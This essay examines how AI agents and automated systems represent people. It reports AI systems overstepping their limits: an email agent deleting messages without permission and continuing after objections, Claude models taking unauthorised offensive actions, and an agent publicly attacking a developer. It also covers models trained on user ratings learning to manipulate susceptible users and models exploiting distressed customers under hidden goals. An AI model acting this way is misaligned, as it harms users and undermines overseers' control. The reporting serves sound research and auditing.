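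AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* is worded more cautiously than some of the headlines, recording that the agent "attempted to delete" emails and attributing the explanation about compaction to Yue. Someone on X suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out.

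Losing the instruction would explain why the agent started, but not why it continued after Yue objected, because an earlier summary could not have removed her objections. Some agent software holds new messages back until a series of tool calls has finished, so the model may not yet have received them. Otherwise, it had received them and did not act on them. It is unclear from Yue's posts which happened.

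The agent had no right to delete the emails, even if she would have approved every deletion, because she had kept that decision for herself. Once her condition was gone from the context, the agent couldn't tell an email she had agreed to delete from one she had never considered.

### What summaries leave out

Yue's case is one person's account of one afternoon, but researchers have measured similar losses. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Qizheng Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that kept notes as it worked through tasks in simulated apps, with a language model rewriting the notes after each task. At one point the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had scored with no notes.

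Much of what an agent discards has no effect on its score, which makes the loss hard to notice. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Tobias Lindenbauer and colleagues tested programming agents whose software hid old tool outputs from the model. This cut the cost roughly in half, and one large model solved 54.8 percent of its problems, compared with 53.8 percent when it kept everything. But the success rate counts only solved problems, so it could not detect the loss of an instruction such as "don't phone my daughter", which has no bearing on whether the code runs. A summary can score well on the measure its designers chose and still omit the agent's obligations to people.

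Some summaries lose more about one group than another. In a 2025 study, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the care records of 617 people in England, made a second version of each with the person's gender changed, and had several language models summarise both. Google's Gemma described men's health problems in more serious terms than the same problems in women. In one pair of summaries, it described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but a woman with otherwise identical notes as independent despite her limitations. Someone who read only the summary might offer her less help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so summarising does not have to introduce it.

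Summaries also tend to drop qualifications. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 model-written summaries of scientific texts with their sources. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise too broadly, for example by turning a finding about the patients in a trial into a claim about patients in general. Asking for accuracy did not help. Research papers differ from an agent's history, but the same error would be dangerous there. "Her daughter can drive her if Maria agrees to the call" might become "her daughter can drive her", which is no longer true.

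Repeated summaries compound the problem. If each one keeps a given instruction with probability q, and the summaries are independent, the chance that it survives n of them is

qⁿ

If q, the chance that a summary keeps the instruction, is 98 percent, the instruction has about a 67 percent chance of surviving twenty summaries. The real figure could be higher, since an instruction that one summary states prominently may be more likely to survive the next. Software can avoid the problem by keeping permissions in a part of the context that it never summarises, if someone has identified them as permissions.

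### Passing information on

People share most personal information on certain terms. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built on this idea in her theory of privacy, which she called contextual integrity. She describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the principle governing the transfer, such as confidentiality. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting where the person shared the information.

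Maria told the clinic about her hip operation so that it could treat her. Passing this on to a surgeon fits the norms under which she shared it. If the clinic's agent books her a taxi, the driver needs to know that she cannot manage a high step, but not that she had the operation. Telling the driver about it would be wrong, even though the surgeon received the same fact, because the recipient and purpose are different.

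In 2024 Yijia Shao and colleagues built PrivacyLens to test whether agents observe privacy norms. They turned 493 examples of sensitive information flows into short stories, and then into records of an agent's work up to its last action. The model had to complete the task, for instance by writing a message. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.7 percent of cases and Llama 3 in 38.7 percent, even with instructions to protect privacy. Both did better when the researchers asked whether sharing the information would be acceptable. The models could often recognise a violation that they went on to commit, which suggests that they had the relevant facts but did not use them.

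AgentDAM, from Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues at Meta in 2025, tested agents on working copies of a shopping site, a forum and a code-sharing site. The agents received private details with each task and were supposed to use only those the task required. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all disclosed sensitive details that the tasks did not require, though extra instructions reduced the leaks.

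A more structured instruction can reduce leaks substantially. Shouju Wang and colleagues (2025) had models list each flow of information in a planned action and judge it before acting. In PrivacyLens scenarios, the leak rate fell from 33.1 to 8.3 percent for GPT-4o and from 36.1 to 7.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The models had the same facts about the people involved in both conditions, so the improvement came from using those facts better.

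Long-term memory makes the task harder. CIMemories, released by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues in late 2025, gives an assistant more than a hundred facts about an invented user, each suitable for some tasks and not for others. GPT-5 inappropriately disclosed 0.1 percent of the facts in a single task, 9.6 percent over 40 tasks, and 25.1 percent when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. An assistant that discloses little on any given day may therefore disclose a lot over a year. Models that made fewer inappropriate disclosures often did so by leaving out facts that the task required, which is another form of the cautious default.

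Agents also leak information when they negotiate with one another. In MAGPIE, a set of 200 group tasks by Gurusha Juneja and colleagues, GPT-5 revealed up to 35.1 percent of the sensitive information it held and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7 percent, despite explicit instructions not to. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

An agent could pass these tests perfectly and still not respect consent, because they compare its behaviour with what people generally find appropriate, and an individual is free to want something else. Suppose Maria has asked her clinic not to phone her daughter about missed appointments. Most patients would probably be glad of such a call, but an agent that followed the usual norm would wrong Maria, much as a score that is right about a group can be wrong about one of its members.

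### Telling a missing fact from a bad motive

All three incidents have rival explanations. The agent may have lacked a fact or an instruction. It may have had the facts and cared too little about the people concerned. It may have been too persistent, or its operator's instructions may have been unclear. Engineers can separate these by running the same job again with one thing changed:

| Possible cause | Change | Result that would support it |
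|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or instruction | Restore the original text word for word | The agent behaves properly |
| Poor values | State plainly who would be affected | The agent acknowledges this and carries on |
| Over-persistence | Remove the obstacle, or let the agent report failure | The agent behaves properly with the same facts about people |
| Unclear instructions | Forbid the action explicitly | The agent obeys, with no new facts about people |

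Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a test of this kind on more serious incidents. It covers four security exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The false statement in their context would be a natural explanation for the unauthorised access.

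The researchers then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. A more accurate representation did not stop the model, which suggests that its values or its attachment to the task played a role. Anthropic calls the actions misaligned, though it notes that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise. The evidence is limited because the model was still instructed to carry out an attack and may not have fully accepted the correction.

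A single rerun without a problem is weak evidence that a fix worked, because the same model can behave differently each time. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, about four runs in five would include no such actions even if nobody had fixed anything. Engineers would need 13 clean runs in a row before the chance of getting that streak without a fix fell below 5 percent.

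They also need a comparison that allows for the effect of a reminder. Suppose an email agent working from a summary deletes emails without permission in 40 of 100 runs. It does so in 12 of 100 when the user's original instruction is restored, and in 38 of 100 when an unrelated sentence of the same length is added instead. The missing instruction would then account for most of the failures, but the remaining 12 would need another explanation. If the instruction had been in the context all along and repeating it reduced the failures, the fault would be that the agent had the instruction but didn't use it.

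Yue's test inbox was a rough version of this comparison. The agent waited for approval there, which fits her explanation, but the two inboxes also differed in size and content. Rerunning the job on the large inbox with her instruction protected from compaction would provide much stronger evidence.

Anthropic could test what explains the Philadelphia tip by telling the model that the form goes to real detectives, without adding any rule about forms. If the model then stopped, it had probably treated the page as a sample. If it stopped only when told not to submit forms, unclear instructions would be the better explanation. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to persistence, in which the model "works around a restriction instead of stopping". That explanation fits a case in which Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database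 without paying the fee. It fits the tip less well, because nothing had blocked the model when it filled in the form.

The attack on Shambaugh would be the hardest to reconstruct. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company had a full record of what the agent was doing. The agent could also edit its own personality file, and the operator does not know when the line "Don't stand down" first appeared there.

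## When leaving a feature out protects people

If the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had found nothing about him online, it could not have made the attack so personal. Information that a system collects to help people carries a similar risk. A hospital with a list of unsteady patients can program its robots to wait for them, but a salesman who gets hold of the list can use it to sell them overpriced stairlifts.

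One response is to keep some features out of a system's representation, even at the cost of some protection. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Information that helps a system protect someone can also help it, or somebody else, to harm them.
2. Somebody is likely to have a reason to use it that way.
3. Leaving the information out would prevent the harm.
4. The harm prevented would outweigh the protection lost.

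Few people dispute that information that helps protect someone can also be used to harm them. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that a model that understands a user's emotional vulnerabilities could exploit them. Cases differ in whether anyone has a motive to misuse the information, whether leaving it out would stop them, and how much protection would be lost.

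### Choosing whom to hit

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wrote twenty rules for driverless cars in 2017. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when a crash is unavoidable. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explains in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that human dignity is inviolable, so nobody may program a car to prefer hitting one kind of person.

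The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed each visitor 13 scenarios in which a driverless car's brakes had failed and asked whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The potential victims came from a set of 20 characters, including old men, doctors and animals. By October 2017 the site had collected more than 30 million responses.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used these responses to model how people decide. They converted each character into features such as "young", "old" and "doctor", and gave each feature a weight. The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everyone it saves. If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, then

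P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

Suppose a respondent's weights are 1 for any person, 0.5 for being young, −0.3 for being old and 0.4 for being a doctor. Swerving would save an old doctor, worth 1.1, and staying on course would save a young adult, worth 1.5. The difference, U, is −0.4, so the model predicts a 40 percent chance that the respondent would swerve.

The model was meant to describe human judgments, although Kim and colleagues also saw it as a step towards cars with human moral values. The website told visitors who was a doctor, but a camera cannot identify one for certain, so a car that used the model would have to treat a guess as a fact. The commission acknowledged that cars did not yet have the information to compare injuries reliably.

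Better sensors would not remove the objection. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and chooses the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. This might reduce deaths, but it would penalise people for protecting themselves. Cars rarely face such a choice, so the German rule sacrifices little protection. The omission seems justified because it also removes a way of ranking people that could do lasting damage to public trust.

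However, age is left out of the representation only when a car must decide whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. The commission's rule 5 calls for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, so a car may still slow down because it has detected a child.

### Hidden criminal records

Leaving a feature out protects people less if the decision-maker wants the information and can guess it. Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms. The laws are meant to give people with records a fair chance. Supporters also hoped they would reduce racial inequality, since Black Americans are more likely to have a record.

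Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested this in a study published in 2018. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a conviction and whether his name suggested he was Black or white. Among employers who asked about records, applicants without a conviction received 63 percent more callbacks than those with one.

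At employers that had to remove the question about criminal records, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more after it. Agan and Starr attribute this to employers guessing from race when they could no longer see records, and exaggerating the real difference in conviction rates. Black applicants with clean records could no longer prove that they had them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems describe a similar mechanism, in which merging people into one category makes group membership informative.

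The experiment measured callbacks, not hiring, and applicants with convictions could still benefit from getting past the form. But the result undermines the assumption that decision-makers ignore a feature when it is left out. The German rule avoids this problem because it forbids the car to act on age at all, whereas the employers lost one source of information about convictions but still had a reason to want it.

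### A rescue drone over Oxford

A planner can also favour one group without representing it or guessing who belongs to it. In *Fair navigation planning*, Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) simulated a drone that searches Oxford for survivors after a disaster. The drone starts in the city centre, has a limited range, and uses census data to find densely populated areas.

The city centre is full of students. When the drone searched thoroughly around the base, more than half of the people it found were aged 20 to 24, an age group that makes up about 15 percent of the city's population. Older people live further out and may need help sooner, so the route disadvantaged them even though age played no part in planning it.

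When the researchers used age data to plan the route, the share aged 20 to 24 fell to between 17 and 22 percent. One of the new routes found slightly more people than the search around the centre. The drone could match the city's age distribution still more closely only by finding fewer people overall.

Some definitions of fairness backfired. A route planned to find equal numbers of men and women found fewer of both than a route planned to match the city's proportions. For example, suppose one route finds 5,200 women and 4,800 men, and another finds 4,000 of each. A planner that selects only for equal numbers would choose the second, even though it finds 2,000 fewer people and neither group gains.

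Brandão and colleagues also tried measuring unfairness separately for each map cell, because a common shortcut for finding routes quickly is to add up a penalty for each cell. The resulting routes were about twice as unfair. This method penalises every neighbourhood that differs from the city average, even when the route as a whole is mixed. The researchers warn that it could steer a robot away from areas where minorities live.

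Planning with demographic data also risks people's privacy. Someone has to collect the data and may leak it, and if the fairness rule is public, the robot's movements could reveal who lives where. For the drone, this risk seems acceptable, since neighbourhood totals expose much less than a file on each resident. Where even totals are unavailable, *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, 2020), a shorter paper on the same drone, suggests being fair to places instead, for example by controlling how often the robot visits each district. That requires no personal data, though it would treat a district of care homes like a district of student flats unless someone adjusted it.

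### Models that find susceptible users

Employers had a reason to guess at criminal records, and training can similarly reward a language model for guessing who is easy to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, it acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like gambling, drugs or theft.

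In the main test, 98 percent of the users rewarded sound advice. The other 2 percent gave high ratings when the therapist encouraged harmful behaviour, and their profiles contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The trained model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training, because those tests did not contain the cues that triggered the encouragement.

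Removing the hint about gullibility did not protect susceptible users. Williams and colleagues replaced it with an arbitrary fact, in a population where half the users were susceptible. Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned faster than it had with the original description. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first, in which case removing the description also removed a reason for caution.

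They then made the profiles identical, so the model could identify susceptible users only from the conversation. The model behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with other users. Hiding the feature made the model's targeting less accurate, so more of the other users got harmful advice.

Leaving out information about people entirely can protect them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers during training, so it cannot target a particular rater's weaknesses. But a chatbot has to learn something about its users to help them, so the better remedy there is to stop rewarding it for pleasing people in harmful ways. That is also difficult, because adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made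 up three quarters of the data.

The users were simulated, and the model was a small one from 2024. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including recent ones, as a company's customer assistant. In one scenario, a customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the company gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, the model cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

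To separate exploitation from ordinary selling, the researchers paired each customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They then calculated

effect = (rise in exploitation for the vulnerable customer) − (rise for the paired customer)

where each rise is the change that the sales goal causes. If the goal raises the rate from 2 to 20 percent for customers short of money and from 2 to 10 percent for the others, the effect is 18 − 8, or 10 percentage points. Across nine open models, the actual effect was 10.4 points for money problems and 6.7 for emotional distress. The newest Gemini model had effects of about 20 points for both.

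Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries to push the sale. But GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers less when they were short of money, and it advised one such customer not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol pursued the company's goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies. The same disclosure can therefore lead one model to exploit a customer and another to protect them. Jiang and colleagues used invented customers and single replies, so they did not measure how many real people would have taken the voucher.

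### The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The European Union's AI Act restricts how AI systems may use information about a person's vulnerabilities, but does not require that the information be withheld from them. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

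The Act covers systems with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. A company could therefore break the law without meaning to, for instance by deploying a chatbot that had learned from user ratings to target susceptible users. A bank could still use a customer's money problems to offer her a cheaper loan.

The conditions leave gaps. A court might not consider a $270 loss to the airline customer significant harm, although 100,000 such losses would total $27 million. Someone distressed after a break-up may not have a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation.

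Enforcement is also hard for outsiders. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise exploitative replies, and it was right about 83 percent of the time when the customer's message was included. But when the company had told the model to hide its goal, the software did barely better than chance at identifying whether the pressure came from the company's instructions. Adding examples of hidden goals to its training helped considerably.

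### Guessing who is under 18

Chatbot companies have strong reasons to represent one vulnerability, being a child. After several teenagers became dangerously dependent on chatbots, in some cases fatally, OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would estimate users' ages and default to the under-18 version of ChatGPT when unsure. It began the rollout in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

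The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the signals used to predict age include the times of day someone uses the service, how old the account is and the age the user gave at signup. For users it classes as minors, ChatGPT blocks material such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and depictions of self-harm. In August, OpenAI introduced a fuller version, ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, says it goes to every user under 18 that the company can detect.

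The system misjudges age in both directions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that it had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version. Suppose Maria opens an account and uses it mostly after school to help her grandson with his homework. Her account might well look like a teenager's because it is new and active at those hours.

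Even a low error rate can affect many adults, because they outnumber minors. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its software misses 12 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It then treats 12,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors, so about a third of the people in the teen version are adults. A stricter threshold would catch more of the minors but would also flag more adults.

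An adult misclassified as a teen can correct the mistake with a selfie or another age check, which some users object to on privacy grounds. Guessing users' ages to protect children thus leads adults to hand over better evidence of their age. The correction may not be permanent. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change and that an account may move to the teen version after its owner has used the adult one.

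Knowing a user's age also does not guarantee protection. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by an institute at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. On an account linked to a parent, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert to the parent. Longer conversations on other accounts also triggered no alerts, though some other safeguards worked. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Torney and Radesky), the same organisation supports separate versions for minors but asks for evidence that the protections work. If they don't, the service collects information about age without providing the protection that justified collecting it.

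### Using a feature only for caution

One possible compromise is to let a planner use a sensitive feature to be more careful with someone, but never less careful, so that the information isn't used against them. A robot could then wait for Maria because she looks unsteady, and a car could slow down for a child.

Protecting one person can endanger another. Suppose a car is passing a child on its left and a cyclist on its right, and each faces a two-in-a-million risk. If the car moves half a metre to the right, the child's risk might fall to one in a million and the cyclist's rise to four. Slowing down would reduce both. The German commission accepted programming that minimises the number of victims only if it reduces the risk to every road user equally, and compared this with compulsory vaccination, which benefits people before anyone knows who will suffer a side effect. Slowing down comes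 much closer to this standard than moving over does, although it rarely benefits everyone equally.

Extra caution can also make service worse. Suppose the clinic's booking agent sends every request from a frail patient to a nurse for approval, which takes two days. Frail patients would then wait longer for appointments than everybody else, although they may need them sooner. Similarly, an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager gets a more limited product because of safeguards meant to protect teenagers.

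The compromise can also leave some vulnerable people less safe. If a hospital's robot waits for everyone and the hospital adds a detector for unsteady people, it may then let the robot pass anyone the detector doesn't flag at speed. In the earlier corridor example, that would include the five unsteady people the detector missed. The robot would become less careful with those five, even though it would be no less careful with anyone the detector flagged. A hospital that promises to use a feature only for caution should therefore compare the robot's behaviour with its behaviour before the feature was available.

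### Sensing without storing

A robot could detect Maria's walking stick, wait for her, and delete the image a second later. A thief couldn't steal a list of unsteady patients, because no list would exist. This works well in a hospital corridor, where the robot needs to know that she uses a stick only while she is nearby.

A bystander can still learn something about a person by watching whether the robot waits. With the detector in the corridor example, 45 of the 140 people the robot waits for are unsteady, so a bystander who sees it wait can raise his estimate that the person is unsteady from 5 percent to 32 percent. Deletion also makes mistakes harder to investigate. If the robot knocks Maria over, the hospital may be unable to find out whether the detector missed her or the planner ignored the detector's flag. A later software update could also start saving the data the robot now deletes.

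Chatbots can store less detailed memories of their users instead of storing none. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave assistants harmless memories of a user's hobbies, work and worries, then made harmful requests. One assistant remembered that its user liked hiking, treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires, and gave detailed instructions. Across five models, adding memories raised the rate of harmful answers by 16 to 244 percent. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 14.5 percent to between 24.5 and 29.3 percent. On four of the five models, the rise was smallest with a system that stores more abstract memories.

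Too little detail can also make a model less safe. In *CASTLE* (2026), a set of tests for educational chatbots, every model had a higher average safety score when given a structured profile of the student. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a profile can help a model give a struggling student suitable advice, while a stored memory that a user hikes can make it treat a dangerous request as harmless. Designers would do better to choose which facts to keep for each kind of decision than to store everything or nothing.

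### Letting people disclose it themselves

If Maria decides what to reveal, nobody has to infer her condition from the way she walks. But disclosure is only partly voluntary when other people draw conclusions from silence. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, 20 of whom have a criminal record, and does not ask about records. If nobody volunteers the information, each applicant has a 20 percent chance of having a record. If 60 of the 80 applicants with clean records say so, half of the remaining 40 have a record. The other 20 clean applicants now have more reason to speak up, and once they do, the employer can tell that everyone still silent has a record.

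This pressure is weaker when people disclose a need to get help, because people without the need usually gain nothing by saying so. But a young child or a confused patient may be unable to explain what they need. Kempermann and colleagues also found that even well-chosen details did not make a chatbot's advice fully safe, and some models would use a customer's mention of money problems to sell her something.

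People can reduce that risk by asking for the treatment they want without giving the reason. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that adults who want more safety support can choose among the available settings. Maria did something similar when she told the clinic that she cannot manage stairs. That is enough for the clinic to book a ground-floor room without knowing whether the cause is a hip operation, a heart condition or a sprained ankle.

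## How to audit the choice of representation

Maria told the clinic about the stairs because she could guess that they mattered. People who are given a risk score usually cannot guess which facts went into it, so someone else has to check whether the score leaves out something important. Testing the score's average accuracy would not reveal the omission.

An auditor could work in this order:

1. List what the organisation owes to the people its system affects.
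2. Write pairs of situations that call for different treatment.
3. Put both situations through the system, and compare the representations and then the actions.
4. Trace each failure to a feature that the system never sensed, discarded or did not use.
5. Add the feature, adopt a cautious default, or leave the decision to people.

This order is a synthesis, and no single source sets it out. The list of duties adapts a method from *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026). The pairs are modelled on HateCheck. Dwork, Kim and colleagues argue in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) that auditors should have the kind of access needed to compare these pairs. The three faults overlap with Li and Shen's analysis of why controllers fail. Moses's cash machine is an example of the cautious default. The option of not automating comes from Andrew Selbst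 and colleagues, who warned in 2019 against assuming that every problem has a technical solution.

### A fraud score for unemployment benefit

Suppose an agency that pays unemployment benefits uses software to score each claim for fraud. A similar real agency is California's Employment Development Department, which uses a Thomson Reuters product. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), the product checks claims against outside data and sorts them into high, medium and low risk. Staff review the results to help them decide whether to ask a claimant for more information. The entry lists three categories of data: personal details such as name and address, criminal records, and the location of mobile devices.

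A wrong fraud score can leave someone without money for rent. CalMatters (2025) reports that California's Employment Development Department paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the Christmas and New Year holidays in 2020, after Thomson Reuters tools scored applicants for fraud. About 600,000 of those claims later turned out to be legitimate. Some of the other 500,000 may have come from genuine claimants who gave up.

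### What the agency owes claimants

Broccia and colleagues adapted their method from safety engineering, where a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Analysts first map a process, including who does what and with which information. They then look for steps where unfair treatment could arise, rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, and propose changes to the process.

For the benefits agency, the list of duties might include these:

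- Never stop paying a genuine claimant without first asking for an explanation.
- Never count homelessness as evidence of fraud.
- Never send a letter to an address where it could put the claimant in danger.
- Never close a claim because of a delay that the claimant could not help.

The auditor lists the facts that each duty depends on, such as who else opens the post at an address. By Moses's principle, the agency must know these facts when it acts.

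Staff may not think of duties that only claimants notice. Broccia and colleagues tested their method on recruitment at two organisations, where human resources managers described the process and commented on the hazards, but no job applicants took part. An audit of the benefits agency should include claimants, especially people who won their money back on appeal.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst and colleagues described five traps for people who turn a social problem into a technical one. The framing trap is to model too small a part of the process. An auditor who examined only the fraud score would miss the letters, the deadlines and the staff who read the results. The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can capture the full meaning of an idea such as fairness. The agency could wrongly flag the same share of claimants in every ethnic group and still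 fail in its duty to ask those claimants for an explanation. The portability trap is to reuse a tool in a setting it was not designed for. A score fitted to claims from the pandemic, when gangs filed many claims under stolen names, might work badly in an ordinary year.

### Writing the pairs

The two situations in a pair should be as similar as possible, apart from a fact that one of the duties depends on. Here are three for the benefits agency:

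| Pair | One situation | The other situation | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared address | Twelve people live in a homeless shelter | Twelve invented people share an address | Pay the residents and investigate the others |
| New town | A woman has moved to escape a violent partner | A thief in the same town is claiming in her name | Pay her at the new address, but stop the thief and warn her |
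| No reply | A claimant misses a deadline because he is in hospital | A claimant misses it because he does not exist | Wait for the patient and close the other claim |

The auditor also needs pairs that should receive the same treatment, such as the same claim filed once under an English name and once under a Vietnamese name. Without them, a system could do well by reacting to every difference, relevant or not. Some conflicts appear only among three or more situations, as in Li and Shen's example, so the auditor should also compare the pairs with one another.

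Two people who work separately can estimate how many pairs they have missed, though no list is certain to be complete. In the recruitment studies, two analysts marked hazards on their own copies of a diagram before comparing notes. At a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff, one found 9 hazards and the other 13, with 7 in common and 15 in total. At a university school with about 150 staff, they found 9 and 11, with 6 in common and 14 in total.

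Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals live in an area:

estimated total = (number A found × number B found) / number both found

The formula gives about 17 hazards for the manufacturer (9 × 13 / 7) and 16.5 for the school (9 × 11 / 6), so the analysts together may have missed about two at each organisation. The analyst who found nine at the manufacturer would have missed at least six if working alone. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the analysts think independently. Some hazards are obvious to everyone, so the true totals are probably higher. A second auditor with a different background, such as a former claimant, would be especially useful.

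The hazards affected about 27 percent of the steps and other elements in the manufacturer's process and 17 percent of those in the school's. They included tailoring a job description to a favoured candidate and reading applications while tired. The managers considered the hazards relevant and most of the proposed remedies appropriate, though they foresaw obstacles to some. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only three managers gave feedback, one of the two analysts had led the method's development, and nobody measured whether hiring became fairer. Broccia and colleagues also did not give the analysts detailed guidance for rating severity and likelihood, or test whether the ratings were reliable. The method is therefore better supported for finding hazards than for ranking them.

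Some remedies can cause new aliasing. The analysts proposed that all applicants use a standard template so that CV layout would not influence reviewers. If the template has no space to explain an employment gap, someone who spent two years caring for a parent will look the same as someone who spent them turning down jobs. Auditors should therefore write new pairs for each remedy.

### Where the difference disappears

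The auditor now puts the pairs through the system and compares the two claims at each stage. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Pair | Agency's records | Reviewer's screen | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared address | Same | Same | Pauses both sets of claims |
| New town | Different | Same | Pauses both claims |
| No reply | Different | Different | Closes both claims |

The claim form has no question about what kind of place an address is, so the agency never collected the information that distinguishes the shelter from the invented claimants' address. The woman who moved had ticked a box saying she had left home for her safety, but the agency's computers discard this answer instead of passing it to the fraud software or the reviewer. In the hospital case, the patient's sister had phoned, and a note of her call was on the reviewer's screen. The reviewer did not use it because the agency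 instructs reviewers to close any claim after ten days without documents.

Occasionally, the agency treats two claims differently even though they have the same representation. This may be chance, or the auditor may have overlooked part of the representation. For example, an experienced reviewer might recognise the shelter's address and ring the manager. Automating the review would remove that safeguard, so the auditor should find out what the reviewer did.

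Because reviewers vary, the auditor needs many copies of each claim, with small changes so that reviewers don't recognise them. Suppose reviewers pause 40 of 50 copies of a shelter resident's claim and 42 of 50 copies of an invented person's claim. The rates differ by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so reviewers might be much better at telling the claims apart than the result suggests. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 450 copies of each claim. The auditor should run the test on a separate copy of the system, so that it does not lead to an accusation against a real person.

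Comparing the data directly is less informative for language models and other learned representations, because two texts nearly always produce slightly different numbers inside the model. The auditor instead has to change one fact at a time and see whether the agent's action changes.

### Why past decisions are not enough

An agency might offer the auditor a file of past claims and scores instead of allowing test claims, but such a file probably contains few pairs of claims that differ in only one respect. Dwork and colleagues give a more general reason for wanting access to the software itself.

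They imagine a medical board that is auditing a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome. In one version, these are the real outcomes. In the other, a computer has drawn them at random from the program's predictions, so that a patient with a predicted 70 percent chance of survival has a 70 percent chance of appearing as a survivor. If the board cannot tell which version it has, the predictions are consistent with everything it is able to check. Dwork and colleagues call this outcome indistinguishability. For every test A that the board might run, it requires that

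| P(A answers "yes" on real outcomes) − P(A answers "yes" on simulated outcomes) | ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance.

The board may have one of four levels of access. It may receive only files and outcomes, or it may also receive the program's prediction for each file. With query access, it can ask for a prediction about any patient, including an invented one. With code access, it can also read the program.

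If the board has only files, outcomes and predictions, a fairly small program can pass all its tests. The program's size needs to grow only in proportion to the size of the tests divided by ε². Under a standard assumption about how long certain counting problems take, Dwork and colleagues prove that with query access, in some cases no program of similar size can pass. A program could therefore satisfy a board that studied its past predictions but fail an equally simple test that used queries.

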